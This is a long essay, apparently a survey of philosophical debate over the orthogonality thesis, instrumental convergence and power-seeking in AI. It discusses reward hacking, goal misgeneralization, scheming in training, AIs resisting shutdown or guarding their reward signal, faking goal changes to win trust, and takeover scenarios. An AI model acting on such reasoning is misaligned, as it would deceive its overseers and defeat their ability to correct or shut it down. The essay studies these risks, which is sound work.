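| Maximize the time people spend watching videos | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plausibly |

In Gallow's example, an agent with the goal of fetching milk quickly has no reason to improve itself or hoard resources, because doing so would only delay the milk. Curing cancer quickly also has an end point, but it is a far more dangerous goal because the task is so much larger that seizing a country's laboratories might speed it up. In a scenario that Thorstad quotes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI with the cancer goal gives every living person several tumours, because that is the quickest way to test its treatments. A goal therefore doesn't have to be fully open-ended to be dangerous.

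The hash goal shows that tractability isn't necessary either. An agent with that goal would almost certainly never succeed, but every additional computer would give it more attempts, so it might take all the computers there are. An agent that wanted the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd would have no reason to take computers, since nothing it did could improve its chances. Tractability is still a useful condition, because it ensures that an agent good at pursuing the goal would get results.

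Watch time is the most worrying of the five goals because a company might reward an AI for it. More viewers and more hours always increase it, and a system that wanted nothing else would have reason to stop people from switching it off. It remains uncertain whether an AI rewarded for watch time would come to want it for its own sake.

### Which goals favour power

Power can be useful for an agent's goals without being worth seeking. Thorstad points out that Bostrom, in stating instrumental convergence, goes from claiming that certain means would help with many goals to claiming that many agents would pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The risk argument needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to a degree that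 permanently disempowered humanity. Gallow similarly notes that being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

The most influential formal result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proves that in certain environments, including many where the agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. To define "most", Turner and colleagues take a reward function, shuffle its rewards among the possible states of the world in every way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action.

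In a simplified case, a patient agent can settle permanently in any one of five states, one of which is being switched off. Five different rewards can be assigned to these states in 120 ways, and the switched-off state gets the highest reward in only 24 of them. In the other 96, the agent does better by staying on.

Thorstad replies by replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has twenty states and there are four others, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in five arrangements out of six. The reasoning that led us to expect most agents to resist shutdown would now lead us to expect most of them to enter Dreamland. One could object that a sensible agent would value the twenty states equally because they are nearly identical, but this objection relies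 on knowledge of the agent's goals, which the shuffling was meant to make unnecessary.

He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at –100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. We can infer how many trained agents will seek power from the proportion of shuffled goals that favour it only if training distributes goals in roughly the same way.

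Even if goals are random, the results are mixed. Gallow supposes that we know nothing about what a superintelligence wants and draws its desires at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it leans towards options that leave less to chance, though the bias is small in his illustration, where the probabilities of choosing each of three options are 38%, 33% and 29%. Over a series of choices, it also leans towards keeping its desires and towards actions that leave it more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. Commenting on an online discussion of his draft, he says that two biases work in opposite directions when it comes to power. More plans begin by seeking power, because power leads to more choices, but those plans also leave more to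 chance. He doesn't know which bias is stronger.

Tarsney explains why knowing that an agent wants power may not tell us what it will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. The table gives the expected scores of two agents that score every outcome either 1 or 0.

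| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes score 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome scores 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants the power to prevent a disaster, while the hard-to-please agent wants the power to bring about a rare success. So we can't say which option an agent would count as more powerful unless we know which kind it is.

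This problem disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, since being able to bring about any outcome is at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney proves that an agent in his model would always accept some risk for a gain in power that expanded its abilities in every direction. He expects near-absolute power to tempt most such agents, unless seeking it is very costly or they already expect to do very well without it. In a world of many strong rivals, like the present human world, instrumental convergence might be much less informative. One agent's gain in power also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. If each friend in a group would accept any other's choice of pizza toppings, they all have complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and aren't willing to defer.

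Premise 3* is weaker than the claim these authors were looking for, because it requires only that some goals favour taking control. Gallow's own results support that. He shows that if we describe outcomes finely enough to include the choice itself, infinitely many desires would make any given option better than every alternative, whether that option is taking control or sitting quietly in a corner. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic doubt about whether the main accounts of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal can support dangerous convergence at all. But for a goal like watch time we don't need a general theorem, because we can ask directly whether control over people and computers would increase it.

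### Competent systems with unintended objectives

The premise about training is empirical, and the older evidence for it comes from two kinds of failure. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for minimizing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no tomatoes, and it stopped watering them. In another case, researchers wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for how high the top of the red block was when it let go. The system learned to stand the red block on its end and let it fall.

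Goal misgeneralization, by contrast, can happen even when the reward is exactly right. The system learns to pursue something that went along with the reward in training, then keeps pursuing it in a new situation where it no longer matches the reward. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys. In a later environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant. In new environments, it kept chopping as fast as it could and destroyed the forest.

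Dung bases a more general argument on reinforcement learning, which developers use at least partly to train most leading AI systems. These include commercial language models, which learn from human feedback after their initial training. He argues that researchers can train a system to excel at maximizing almost any reward function, with exceptions such as a reward so rare that the system almost never gets it. Large models capable of sophisticated processing can learn to maximize something as simple as a video-game score, and systems with superhuman skill have gone in circles indefinitely because doing so earned points. So skill at getting reward varies independently of what is rewarded, much as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

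The step from rewards to goals is less secure. Dung suggests that the reward function determines the system's final goal, at least if having a goal just means behaving in a certain pattern. But the agent in the keys-and-chests experiment was rewarded for opening chests and behaved as though its goal was to get keys. Reward and goal can therefore differ even on a behavioural account of goals. This weakens Dung's claim, but it doesn't support the view that competent systems always end up with the goals their designers intended.

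Dung leaves two larger questions open. One is whether a wide variety of rewards could produce the ability to solve many complex real-world problems. If only a few could, training a system to be generally intelligent would restrict the goals it could end up with. The other is what counts as the goal of a system trained in other ways, since some philosophers deny that a system that has only learned to imitate examples can have goals. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that models trained on human text are good at pursuing any goal a person might plausibly have. That would restrict the possible goals, but many harmful ones would remain.

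Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but denies that they support the conclusion. He says that no existing example of goal misgeneralization comes close to the degree a catastrophe would require, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. He argues that a system that has read most of what people have written is less likely to confuse keys with chests. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would give tumours to all living humans to speed up the research, it refused and said that its aim was to reduce suffering and save lives.

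This makes it less likely that a future system would misunderstand the instruction. But it is weak evidence about the system's goals, since a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what an agent does when a reward depends on its results. Dung distinguishes between understanding what one ought to do and wanting to do it, and a system could give Thorstad's correct answer without wanting to act on it. On the other hand, the block and tomato examples show that a system can competently pursue an unintended objective, but they are little evidence of how often a much more capable system would end up with a goal worth taking over the world for.

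### Possible and likely

A critic can accept premises 1 to 4 in their weaker form and still think that the danger is negligible. Engineers could build a lift that drops its passengers, but this doesn't show that lifts usually do. In a footnote, Bostrom describes the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is "logically possible", and Armstrong says that its relevance to AI designers is mainly limited to a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. The thesis's name can mislead, because people often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". If intelligence and good goals were uncorrelated, an AI's intelligence would be no evidence about whether its goals were good. The possibility of a brilliant paperclip maximizer doesn't establish that they are uncorrelated.

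Bostrom's own paper contains reasons to expect a connection. He lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want or do, and only one relies on instrumental convergence. He says we can also predict that an AI will have a particular goal if competent designers set out to give it that goal. Third, an AI made by copying a human mind might inherit human motives, though he warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

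The critic can add to this list. Almost everyone who builds AI wants it not to kill people, so harmful goals would arise only despite the efforts of nearly the whole industry. Developers may find it no harder to train systems with acceptable goals than systems with other goals. They may mostly build systems for limited tasks, without open-ended goals. Or systems that learn to predict how people behave may acquire some of people's concern for one another in the process. Any of these could make harmful goals very rare even if every form of orthogonality is true.

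A small calculation shows how little the strong version settles. Suppose that exactly 1,000 final goals are possible, that 990 of them are misaligned and ten are harmless, and that strong orthogonality is true of all of them, so no goal makes an agent less efficient. Suppose also that training is $w$ times as likely to produce any given harmless goal as any given misaligned one. The probability that an AI ends up with a misaligned goal is then

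$$\frac{990}{990 + 10w}$$

| Training favours each harmless goal by | Probability of a misaligned goal |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99% |
| 99 to 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 to 1 | About 1% |

Strong orthogonality holds in every row, so it gives no information about $w$. A misaligned goal can also be likely when orthogonality is badly wrong. Suppose a capable AI can have only eleven goals, of which ten are harmless and the other is watch time. If developers reward watch time and training instils that goal in six systems out of ten, the probability of a misaligned goal is 60%, higher than in two of the three rows above.

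Another commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* wrote that only a very weak form of orthogonality is needed for dangerously unaligned AI to be "the default". A very weak form is enough to show that such AI is possible, but showing that it is the default also requires a premise about how training selects goals. Carlsmith's version of the argument includes the premise that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive, and this premise needs its own evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that such evidence is missing from a recent statement of the case by Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold that AIs trained by something like present methods will have preferences very different from ours. According to the essay, they rely mainly on an analogy with evolution.

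### Counting possible goals

The most common attempt to fill the gap is a counting argument: there are many more misaligned goals than aligned ones, so an AI will probably have a misaligned goal unless there is a good reason to expect otherwise. Carlsmith used an argument of this type in a later report about scheming, which means behaving well in training to pursue other goals afterwards. He argued that schemers could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high rewards, while an AI that earned high rewards without scheming would need fairly specific goals, so there are, in a sense, more ways to be a schemer.

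Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 sample problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about $10^{430,096,561}$ ways to assign answers to all the problems while getting the 992 samples right. Almost all of these assignments get nearly every other problem wrong, so by counting we should expect the network to memorize its examples and fail on new ones. But such networks do learn to add numbers they have not seen.

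The range of possibilities also includes the bad networks. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately searched for networks that did well on the training examples and badly on new ones. They found many, often with internal settings similar to those of the network that ordinary training produced. In a test where guessing would score 50%, the bad networks scored below 53% on new examples, while the network from ordinary training scored 98.5%. This is a close parallel to the case of goals, because training avoided the bad solutions even though many existed.

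Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probability to every outcome when we know of no reason to favour any. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. Suppose an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and we draw a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until we know how the line is produced. According to the essay, choosing an AI's goals at random likewise has no definite meaning until we know how the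 goals are produced.

Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay answered that possibilities shouldn't all count equally. Some functions correspond to far more settings of a network's internal numbers than others do, and simple functions tend to correspond to more. If we weight each possibility accordingly, counting no longer implies that networks can't add. The commenters who defended a counting argument think misaligned goals would still have most of the weight, because many such goals are simple, whereas a goal like being helpful in the way people intend takes more information to specify.

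One of these commenters also pointed to a difference between goals and arithmetic. A network that has learned the wrong rule for addition will usually get sums wrong in training, which exposes the error. But an AI that understands it is in training, and wants to be free to pursue some other goal later, has a reason to give correct answers whatever that goal is, so good performance would tell us very little about its goals. This is the strongest reply to the parallel with addition, but it assumes a system that already plans ahead and has a lasting goal of its own. The same commenter accepted that counting would be negligible evidence if there were other reasons to rule out such systems.

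Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities adds once we have weighted them. Suppose a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every number between 0 and 1 is the wrong value for the probability of heads, but we can still be confident that the right value is close to 0.6. The commenter's AI example was an agent trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of learning to get the coin. When researchers put the coin somewhere else in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the agent learned the intended rule, even though an enormous number of strange rules would also have fitted those few episodes.

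Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't by itself justify such a low one, but they also give other reasons. For example, they claim that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it was no longer in a test. They also think that an AI's goals are just a way of describing its behaviour, so if training produces the right behaviour in every situation the AI is likely to meet, there is no further question about whether it has the right goal. This view is reassuring only to the extent that training covers the situations that matter, and developers can't safely include an opportunity to take control from humanity.

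In the discussion of the 2026 essay, a defender of the counting argument said that almost any way of choosing minds at random would make friendly ones extremely rare, unless someone built a preference for friendliness into the method. The author answered with an example from biology. Of all the possible genomes that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly because it favours them. The author thinks we don't yet know how hard it would be to create a training process that favours not killing people as reliably as evolution favours legs. The author accepts that counting gives some evidence in the meantime, but less of it the more the random choice differs from how developers actually train AI systems.

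## The view that goals and competence are entangled

Several critics of strong orthogonality argue that an AI's goals could affect its competence even if intelligence did nothing to make it kind. They accept that a brilliant machine might have goals that people find pointless or terrible, but they doubt that a designer could give a powerful planner any tractable goal without extra difficulty. Each critic describes a mechanism that would make some goals harder to give such a planner than others. The AI risk argument depends on which goals add little difficulty, because those are the goals that the most capable agents could have.

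### Preparing for one goal or for all of them

A planner-plus-objective agent works out at every step what each of its options would lead to. According to *Orthogonality is expensive*, this is so slow that designers usually train a system to go directly from a situation to an action, or to a quick estimate of the reward that will follow. The reward then shapes everything the system has learned, so a new reward means more training. Designers can also train the whole system end to end on a single reward. If the colour of a door never affected that reward, the system may never learn to represent the colour, and would then lack the information it needs to pursue a later goal that depends on it.

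The essay treats this as a trade-off. A fully flexible agent has to store information that it doesn't need for its current goal but might need for another, and forgo shortcuts that suit only one task. The steepness of the trade-off could determine whether the future holds one very general system, several of them, or a great many narrow specialists. The trade-off concerns orthogonality at runtime, where one agent can switch between goals, rather than orthogonality in design. The author originally put this distinction in a footnote, but moved it into the main text after a commenter objected that orthogonality in design was the core of the thesis.

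Reinforcement learning theory quantifies the difference. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that first explores a world without any reward. After exploration ends, someone, possibly an adversary, chooses a reward. The agent must then use only the data it already has to find a policy whose expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

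The method first learns, for each state of the world, a policy that reaches that state as often as possible, ignoring states that no policy could reach with more than a tiny probability. It then runs a mixture of these policies and uses the results to estimate where each action leads. Finally, it gives those estimates and any specified reward to an ordinary planner. The result is a planner-plus-objective agent that has learned its world model from experience.

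For a world with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where each attempt lasts $H$ steps, the number of attempts needed is roughly

$$\frac{SAH^2}{\epsilon^2} \ \text{ for one known reward, and at least } \ \frac{S^2AH^2}{\epsilon^2} \ \text{ for any later reward,}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The second number is $S$ times the first. In a grid of 100 squares, being ready for every reward takes about 100 times as much exploration as learning one. Roughly speaking, an agent with a single reward needs to know how good each action's consequences are on average, which is one number. An agent that must be ready for anything needs the probability of each of the $S$ places where the action might lead. Theorists knew less about the effect of long tasks. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) described it as an open problem whether a long horizon makes this kind of learning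 much harder.

A paperclip maximizer doesn't need the extra factor of $S$ in data, because it has to be ready for only one goal. The formula for a single reward depends on the size of the world, the length of the task and the accuracy required, but not on whether the reward is for paperclips or for healthy patients, so it gives no reason to expect harmless goals to take less data to learn. Developers may well want to collect the extra data needed for general readiness, because in the 100-state world, learning 300 goals separately would take about three times as much exploration as preparing for all of them at once. That data would be just as useful for harmful rewards as for harmless ones.

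Learned shortcuts make a system less competent at goals far from the reward it was trained on. This could be a protection, because a thief who gave a harmful goal to a system trained to run a hospital might get a much less competent agent. But a system trained to maximize watch time would be equally hard to redirect towards something better.

### Goals that depend on old concepts

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has argued for a broader kind of entanglement, which she calls the obliqueness thesis. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. The name refers to a diagram in which goals and intelligence would be at right angles if they were independent, and would lie along a diagonal if intelligence forced every agent towards the same goal. Taylor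 expects something in between, in which agents' goals tend to change as they get smarter but do not all become the same. She roughly guesses that the angle is only three degrees from the diagonal, while one commenter guessed sixty, but she admits that it is unclear what question her number is an answer to.

Her argument about concepts is the most relevant to AI risk. We have to state a goal in terms of what we think exists, and a more intelligent agent may come to think that different things exist. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that wants to maximize the number of souls that go to heaven and then works out that there is no heaven. The problem is milder for a goal about paperclips, but fundamental physics has no term for them, so an AI that thinks in terms of physics must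 decide which arrangements of matter count as paperclips.

Taylor doubts that an agent has a satisfactory general way to decide how to translate its goal into a new theory. If the new theory only added detail to the old one, the agent could translate its goal directly. But scientific changes are seldom like that, and the old concepts have to be stretched to fit. The agent could look for the translation that stretches them least, but it would need a way to measure stretching, and choosing a measure looks like adopting a new preference.

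It is less clear whether this happens often. In the discussion of the 2026 essay, a commenter pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another replied that gaining or losing a belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. The two examples are compatible, because someone who stops believing in God may no longer think that the object of their devotion exists, while a physics course gives students no reason to doubt that paintings exist. By this standard, a goal about paperclips should be fairly stable, since learning more about the world wouldn't normally lead an AI to conclude that paperclips don't exist.

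Human values might survive less well. An AI that could copy minds, merge them or run them at different speeds would have to decide what counts as one person, or as a person's consent, and these questions seem harder than what counts as a paperclip. Taylor thinks a superintelligence could not share human values as they are now. Goals about things that appear in any good theory of the world, such as energy or computation, would survive most easily. An AI that wanted as much of either as possible would be extremely dangerous.

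She also points out that a goal takes less code if it reuses concepts the agent already needs. An agent that thinks largely by finding mathematical analogies could have a goal about mathematical structures with little extra code. A system trained on human writing already has a detailed concept of kindness, which is encouraging, but it also has detailed concepts of revenge and conquest.

A more technical argument starts from the fact that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. She loses 10 points if she gets wet and 1 point if she carries an umbrella, whatever the weather. Taking the umbrella has an expected score of –1 and leaving it –2, so she takes it. Ben thinks the chance of rain is 50%, but he gives everything that happens on a rainy day a quarter of the weight that Ann does. His scores are –0.625 and –1.25, which are Ann's multiplied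 by 0.625. The same scaling applies to any other choice that depends on the rain, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether Ben expects rain more than Ann or minds it less.

Taylor infers that intelligence probably changes values because it changes beliefs, although she considers this one of her weaker arguments. This conclusion doesn't follow from the example. If Ann and Ben hear the same forecast and revise their beliefs by the same rule, they will go on making the same choices, and neither will have to change what they value.

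### Influence, sensation and complexity

Christiano's doubts about strong orthogonality concern what happens inside a powerful agent. In the comments on the Arbital article, he gave three examples of how the thesis might fail.

The first begins with the idea that such an agent contains many internal processes, some of which are better at spreading than at serving the agent's overall goal, much as departments in a large company may pursue bigger budgets. Keeping these processes in check takes constant effort. An agent that wanted only to expand its own influence might need less of that effort, since it could let its character drift in whatever direction competition favoured. Taylor makes the related point that a system searching through huge numbers of programs may find one that can plan for itself and take over the system.

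Christiano concedes that an agent may need this internal discipline to behave competently at all, in which case no goal would be at a special disadvantage. But if he is right that an agent pursuing influence needs less of it, then the goals of making paperclips and promoting human welfare are both at a disadvantage to the pursuit of influence, which is close to the worst goal a powerful AI could have.

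His second example is that some useful algorithms may work by optimizing what the agent senses. Making them serve a goal about the outside world might then take a constant fraction of the agent's resources, which would violate the inequality for strong orthogonality. The article itself mentions that such a limitation could arise because an agent retraining parts of itself may be able to check only the results that show up in its sensory data.

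The favoured goal here might be to keep a reward signal as high as possible. An AI that wanted a high signal for as long as possible would have reason to guard the equipment and stop people from changing it. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that seems to want something in the world but actually wants a high reading on an internal meter, and they regard this as a real concern. The penalized goals include making paperclips the AI can't observe and protecting the welfare of anyone whose condition its sensors don't register.

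The third example concerns the extra work that a complicated goal creates for an agent. If only one in a billion of an organization's documents mentions its purpose, a team that reads a million of them will almost certainly never see that purpose, so it can't take it into account. Christiano argues that if an AI devoted only a billionth of its storage or internal communication to its goal, much of its behaviour would likewise have to be independent of that goal. Strong orthogonality relies on something like this independence, as in the example of laying track for ore carts. But if middle-sized parts of the agent need information about the goal, a longer goal means more work.

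An agent could save space by having an indirect goal, such as wanting whatever is written in a particular envelope. Christiano replies that even this instruction might take more space than the simplest goals do in full. If so, simple goals would keep some advantage, but it might be tiny, and it would violate the inequality only if it grew with the size of the task or the goal. Simple goals include fetching a carton of milk as well as maximizing paperclips. Human values are probably among the most complicated goals.

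Christiano offers all three as possibilities. He says the second might just be another way of describing the first, and he thinks our general ignorance of how such agents would work matters more than any particular example. That ignorance is a good reason to avoid near-certainty about strong orthogonality, but it is little evidence that the penalties are large.

### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published in April 2026 under the name lumpenspace, mainly argues that if a goal puts an AI at even a small disadvantage, competition between AIs could give us reason to expect other goals. It follows the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks agents come to want the things we call instrumental, such as resources and greater capability, for their own sake. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but denies that we should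 expect one to emerge after realistic training, self-modification and competition.

The essay's reason is that simple, fixed goals carry a "compute penalty". An AI that keeps wanting paperclips has to preserve the concept as its understanding of physics changes, keep treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that it acquired the goal by accident, and reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. It has to do this while competing with AIs that pursue capability directly. The essay's main example of goals that grew with intelligence is humans, whose ancestors' drives to explore and gain status have somehow led to rockets, category theory and the Large Hadron Collider.

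Some commenters replied that none of this contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Competition makes some goals more common than others, but the thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build. lumpenspace defended the essay's choice of target by citing a small poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and final goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also criticizes this confusion.

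A large enough compute penalty would contradict strong orthogonality, because Yudkowsky does not count the work of keeping a goal as part of the search for ways to achieve it. The size of the penalty depends largely on how often the AI has to do this work. If it redefines "paperclip" once after each scientific revolution, the extra compute would be negligible in a large project. If it has to translate between physics and paperclips every time it makes a decision, the translation could take up a constant fraction of all the compute it uses. The essay doesn't show which is more likely.

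It also doesn't explain why learning where a goal came from would weaken the goal. A commenter pointed out that he knows evolution gave him his values without any regard for what is good, and he still cares about them. A paperclip maximizer could likewise know that its goal was an accident of training and consider that irrelevant to how many paperclips there should be.

It is also doubtful that selection always favours intelligence. Thinking uses energy, and competition can eliminate intelligence that uses more energy than it helps to gain. One commenter suggested that vast numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete a few clever ones, as ants do well without being clever. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment beyond their ability to adapt. Another commenter imagined self-copying space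 probes with just enough intelligence to spread and consume, like locusts. Either outcome would be worrying, because neither an AI that wanted ever more intelligence nor a swarm of such probes would have any reason to leave people the resources they need.

The essay does not promise safety, and it predicts that most of the near-term danger will come from narrow optimizers with access to laboratories, money and the means to attack computer systems. It says the biggest weakness in its argument is that an AI with a pointless goal may need to win only once. If such an AI gained control quickly enough, it could suppress its rivals before competition affected its goals. The essay replies that the AI would still need great intelligence to keep control, repair itself and police its descendants. In the discussion, lumpenspace compared such an AI to the British Empire, which was highly inventive before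 it stagnated and broke up.

These replies concern the long run. Even if an AI that had conquered the world eventually lost interest in paperclips or was replaced by something cleverer, the catastrophe would already have happened.

### Goals that other agents distrust

Selection works by eliminating agents, but an agent might also give up its goal deliberately in order to survive. Miller and colleagues explain how this could be rational. Suppose an AI would gain 10 paperclips if Alice cooperated, and it promises her a reward that would reduce its gain to 7. Once she has cooperated, the AI does better by cheating her and keeping all 10. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the AI gets nothing. But suppose it first changes its goal, in a way she can observe, so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 5 paperclips. It would now score 7 by keeping its promise and only 5 by breaking it. Alice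 therefore cooperates, and the AI ends up with 7 paperclips instead of none.

How far such changes go depends on the other agents the AI faces. Miller and colleagues accept that the full orthogonality thesis applies to an AI that is by far the most powerful agent. An AI that faces a few agents whose treatment of it matters will probably make some changes. In the most extreme environment, many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, the slightest disadvantage is fatal, and they can't agree to compete less. Each would then devote almost all of its utility function to influencing other agents, because any AI that kept more of its original goal would die.

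This mechanism penalizes goals that make an agent hard to trust or easy to exploit. It favours keeping promises, but it can also favour revenge, extortion and refusing any deal that gives the other side a fair share. In a negotiation over $100, an agent that would hate to get less than $80 may well get $80. Even in the extreme environment, the AIs might not all end up with the same goal, since a mixture of aggressive and passive agents could be stable.

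People might benefit if an AI began changing its goals to win trust while they could still switch it off. In the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, a paperclip maximizer gives half the weight in its utility function to its programmers' wishes because they would not believe a promise. It later adds human flourishing. By the time it is powerful enough to kill everyone, it no longer wants to. This is the most hopeful outcome that any of these critics describe. But Miller and colleagues point out that the AI would have preferred to fake the change, so the outcome depends on people being able to read its goals accurately. An AI that became powerful before it met any agents worth impressing would have no such reason to care about us.

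### What the favoured goals have in common

The table shows which goals each mechanism would affect and whether people would be safe with the ones it favours.

| Mechanism | Goals it penalizes | Goals it favours | Are the favoured goals safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned shortcuts | Goals far from the training reward | The goal the system was trained for, and similar ones | Only if the training reward was safe |
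| Changing concepts | Goals about things that better theories describe differently, perhaps including people | Goals about energy, computation and the like | No, if they are open-ended |
| Reused concepts | Goals that need concepts the agent has no other use for | Goals made from concepts it already has | Some are and some aren't |
| Influence-seeking parts | Any fixed goal that takes effort to protect | Expanding one's own influence | No |
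| Sensory objectives | Goals about the world beyond the sensors | A high reward signal | No, if the agent can gain by seizing control of the signal |
| Cost of complex goals | Goals that take a lot of space to specify, probably including human values | Simple goals | Some are and some aren't |
| Selection for intelligence | Narrow goals that never change | More intelligence and more options | No |
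| Bargaining with other agents | Goals that others distrust or can exploit | Keeping promises, but also making credible threats | Only for those whose cooperation the agent needs |

We can now say how much of the realizability challenge survives. Let $E$ be the set of achievable goals that efficient agents could pursue, and let $D$ be the set of dangerous goals. Any of the eight mechanisms would refute the premise that efficient agents could pursue every achievable goal, if the penalty were severe. The premise that they could pursue some dangerous goals is false only if

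$$E \cap D = \varnothing$$

which means that every goal left in $E$ is harmless. None of the mechanisms in the table has that effect. Several would leave mainly dangerous goals.

A mechanism unrelated to danger would be very unlikely to remove every dangerous goal. Suppose there are 1,000 achievable goals, 100 of them dangerous, and the realizability challenge eliminates 950. If every set of 50 survivors is equally likely, the chance that all 50 are harmless is about 0.4%. Real mechanisms don't eliminate goals at random, so this number shouldn't be used as an estimate. But the example shows that anyone who relies on the challenge for reassurance needs a mechanism that eliminates dangerous goals in particular, not just evidence that most goals are impractical.

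The critics have a better case against the claim that we can predict very little about what capable AIs will want. If any of these mechanisms is strong, some goals will be far more common than others among the most capable agents. That may count against strong orthogonality and also make a particular danger easier to foresee.

### Would a failure of orthogonality be bad news?

Christiano concluded from his examples that "most plausible failures of orthogonality are bad news, perhaps very bad news", as he wrote on Arbital. According to the article, he gives significant probability to the possibility that only some tractable goals could remain stable in a powerful AI with limited resources, and that these might not include friendly ones. This isn't his main hypothesis. If it were true, developers might have to choose between a good AI and a competitive one. Christiano doesn't think a small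 loss of efficiency would be disastrous, so he is mainly claiming that such failures would make things worse, not how much worse.

The table broadly supports him about the direction. In four of the eight rows, the mechanism favours goals that would usually be dangerous, and in the other four the result depends on the circumstances. None of the mechanisms reliably favours good goals. But he was considering processes within an agent and competition between agents, and developers also apply selection pressure. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that if AI improves slowly, and people delete any system that tries to do something misaligned, they will create an evolutionary pressure towards friendliness.

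This would be good news, and it realistically describes part of what developers try to do. The commenter added the condition that the AI must not be deceptive. If it can hide its goals, deletion will favour AIs that are good at hiding them. The pressure also affects which AIs survive testing and doesn't make friendly ones more efficient, so it could coexist with any of the penalties in the table.

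Another participant in that discussion doubted that a rough correlation between competence and good values would help much. If acceptable goals were a thin thread running through the space of all goals, almost any push not exactly along the thread would move an AI off it. A partial correlation would help only if the acceptable region were large. This argument gives some further support to Christiano's pessimism, but it assumes that small departures from human values are unacceptable, whereas Thorstad's system that slightly overvalues green tea would be off the thread and still harmless.

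The clearest way goals and competence could be entangled that would be good news is if competence brought human-like goals with it. None of the critics in this section defends that view.

### Non-orthogonality and control

Armstrong (2012), in *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, points out a further consequence of denying the orthogonality thesis. If every superintelligence inevitably arrives at the true morality, its creators can do nothing to prevent this, and the superintelligence is therefore uncontrollable. Armstrong aimed the argument at philosophers who believe that a superintelligence would become moral but doubt that AI could be very powerful. He said he knew quite a few people who had not connected the two ideas.

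For full convergence, this is correct but nearly true by definition. One commenter compared it to a superintelligent oracle. If every such oracle inevitably gives the same answer to the same question, its creators can't make it give a different one. Nobody finds that alarming, because we want the oracle to be right. Another commenter observed that someone who expects a superintelligence to discover the true morality may be equally happy to lose control of it. There could still be a reason to want control in the meantime, since the AI might destroy the Earth before it had worked out that this was wrong.

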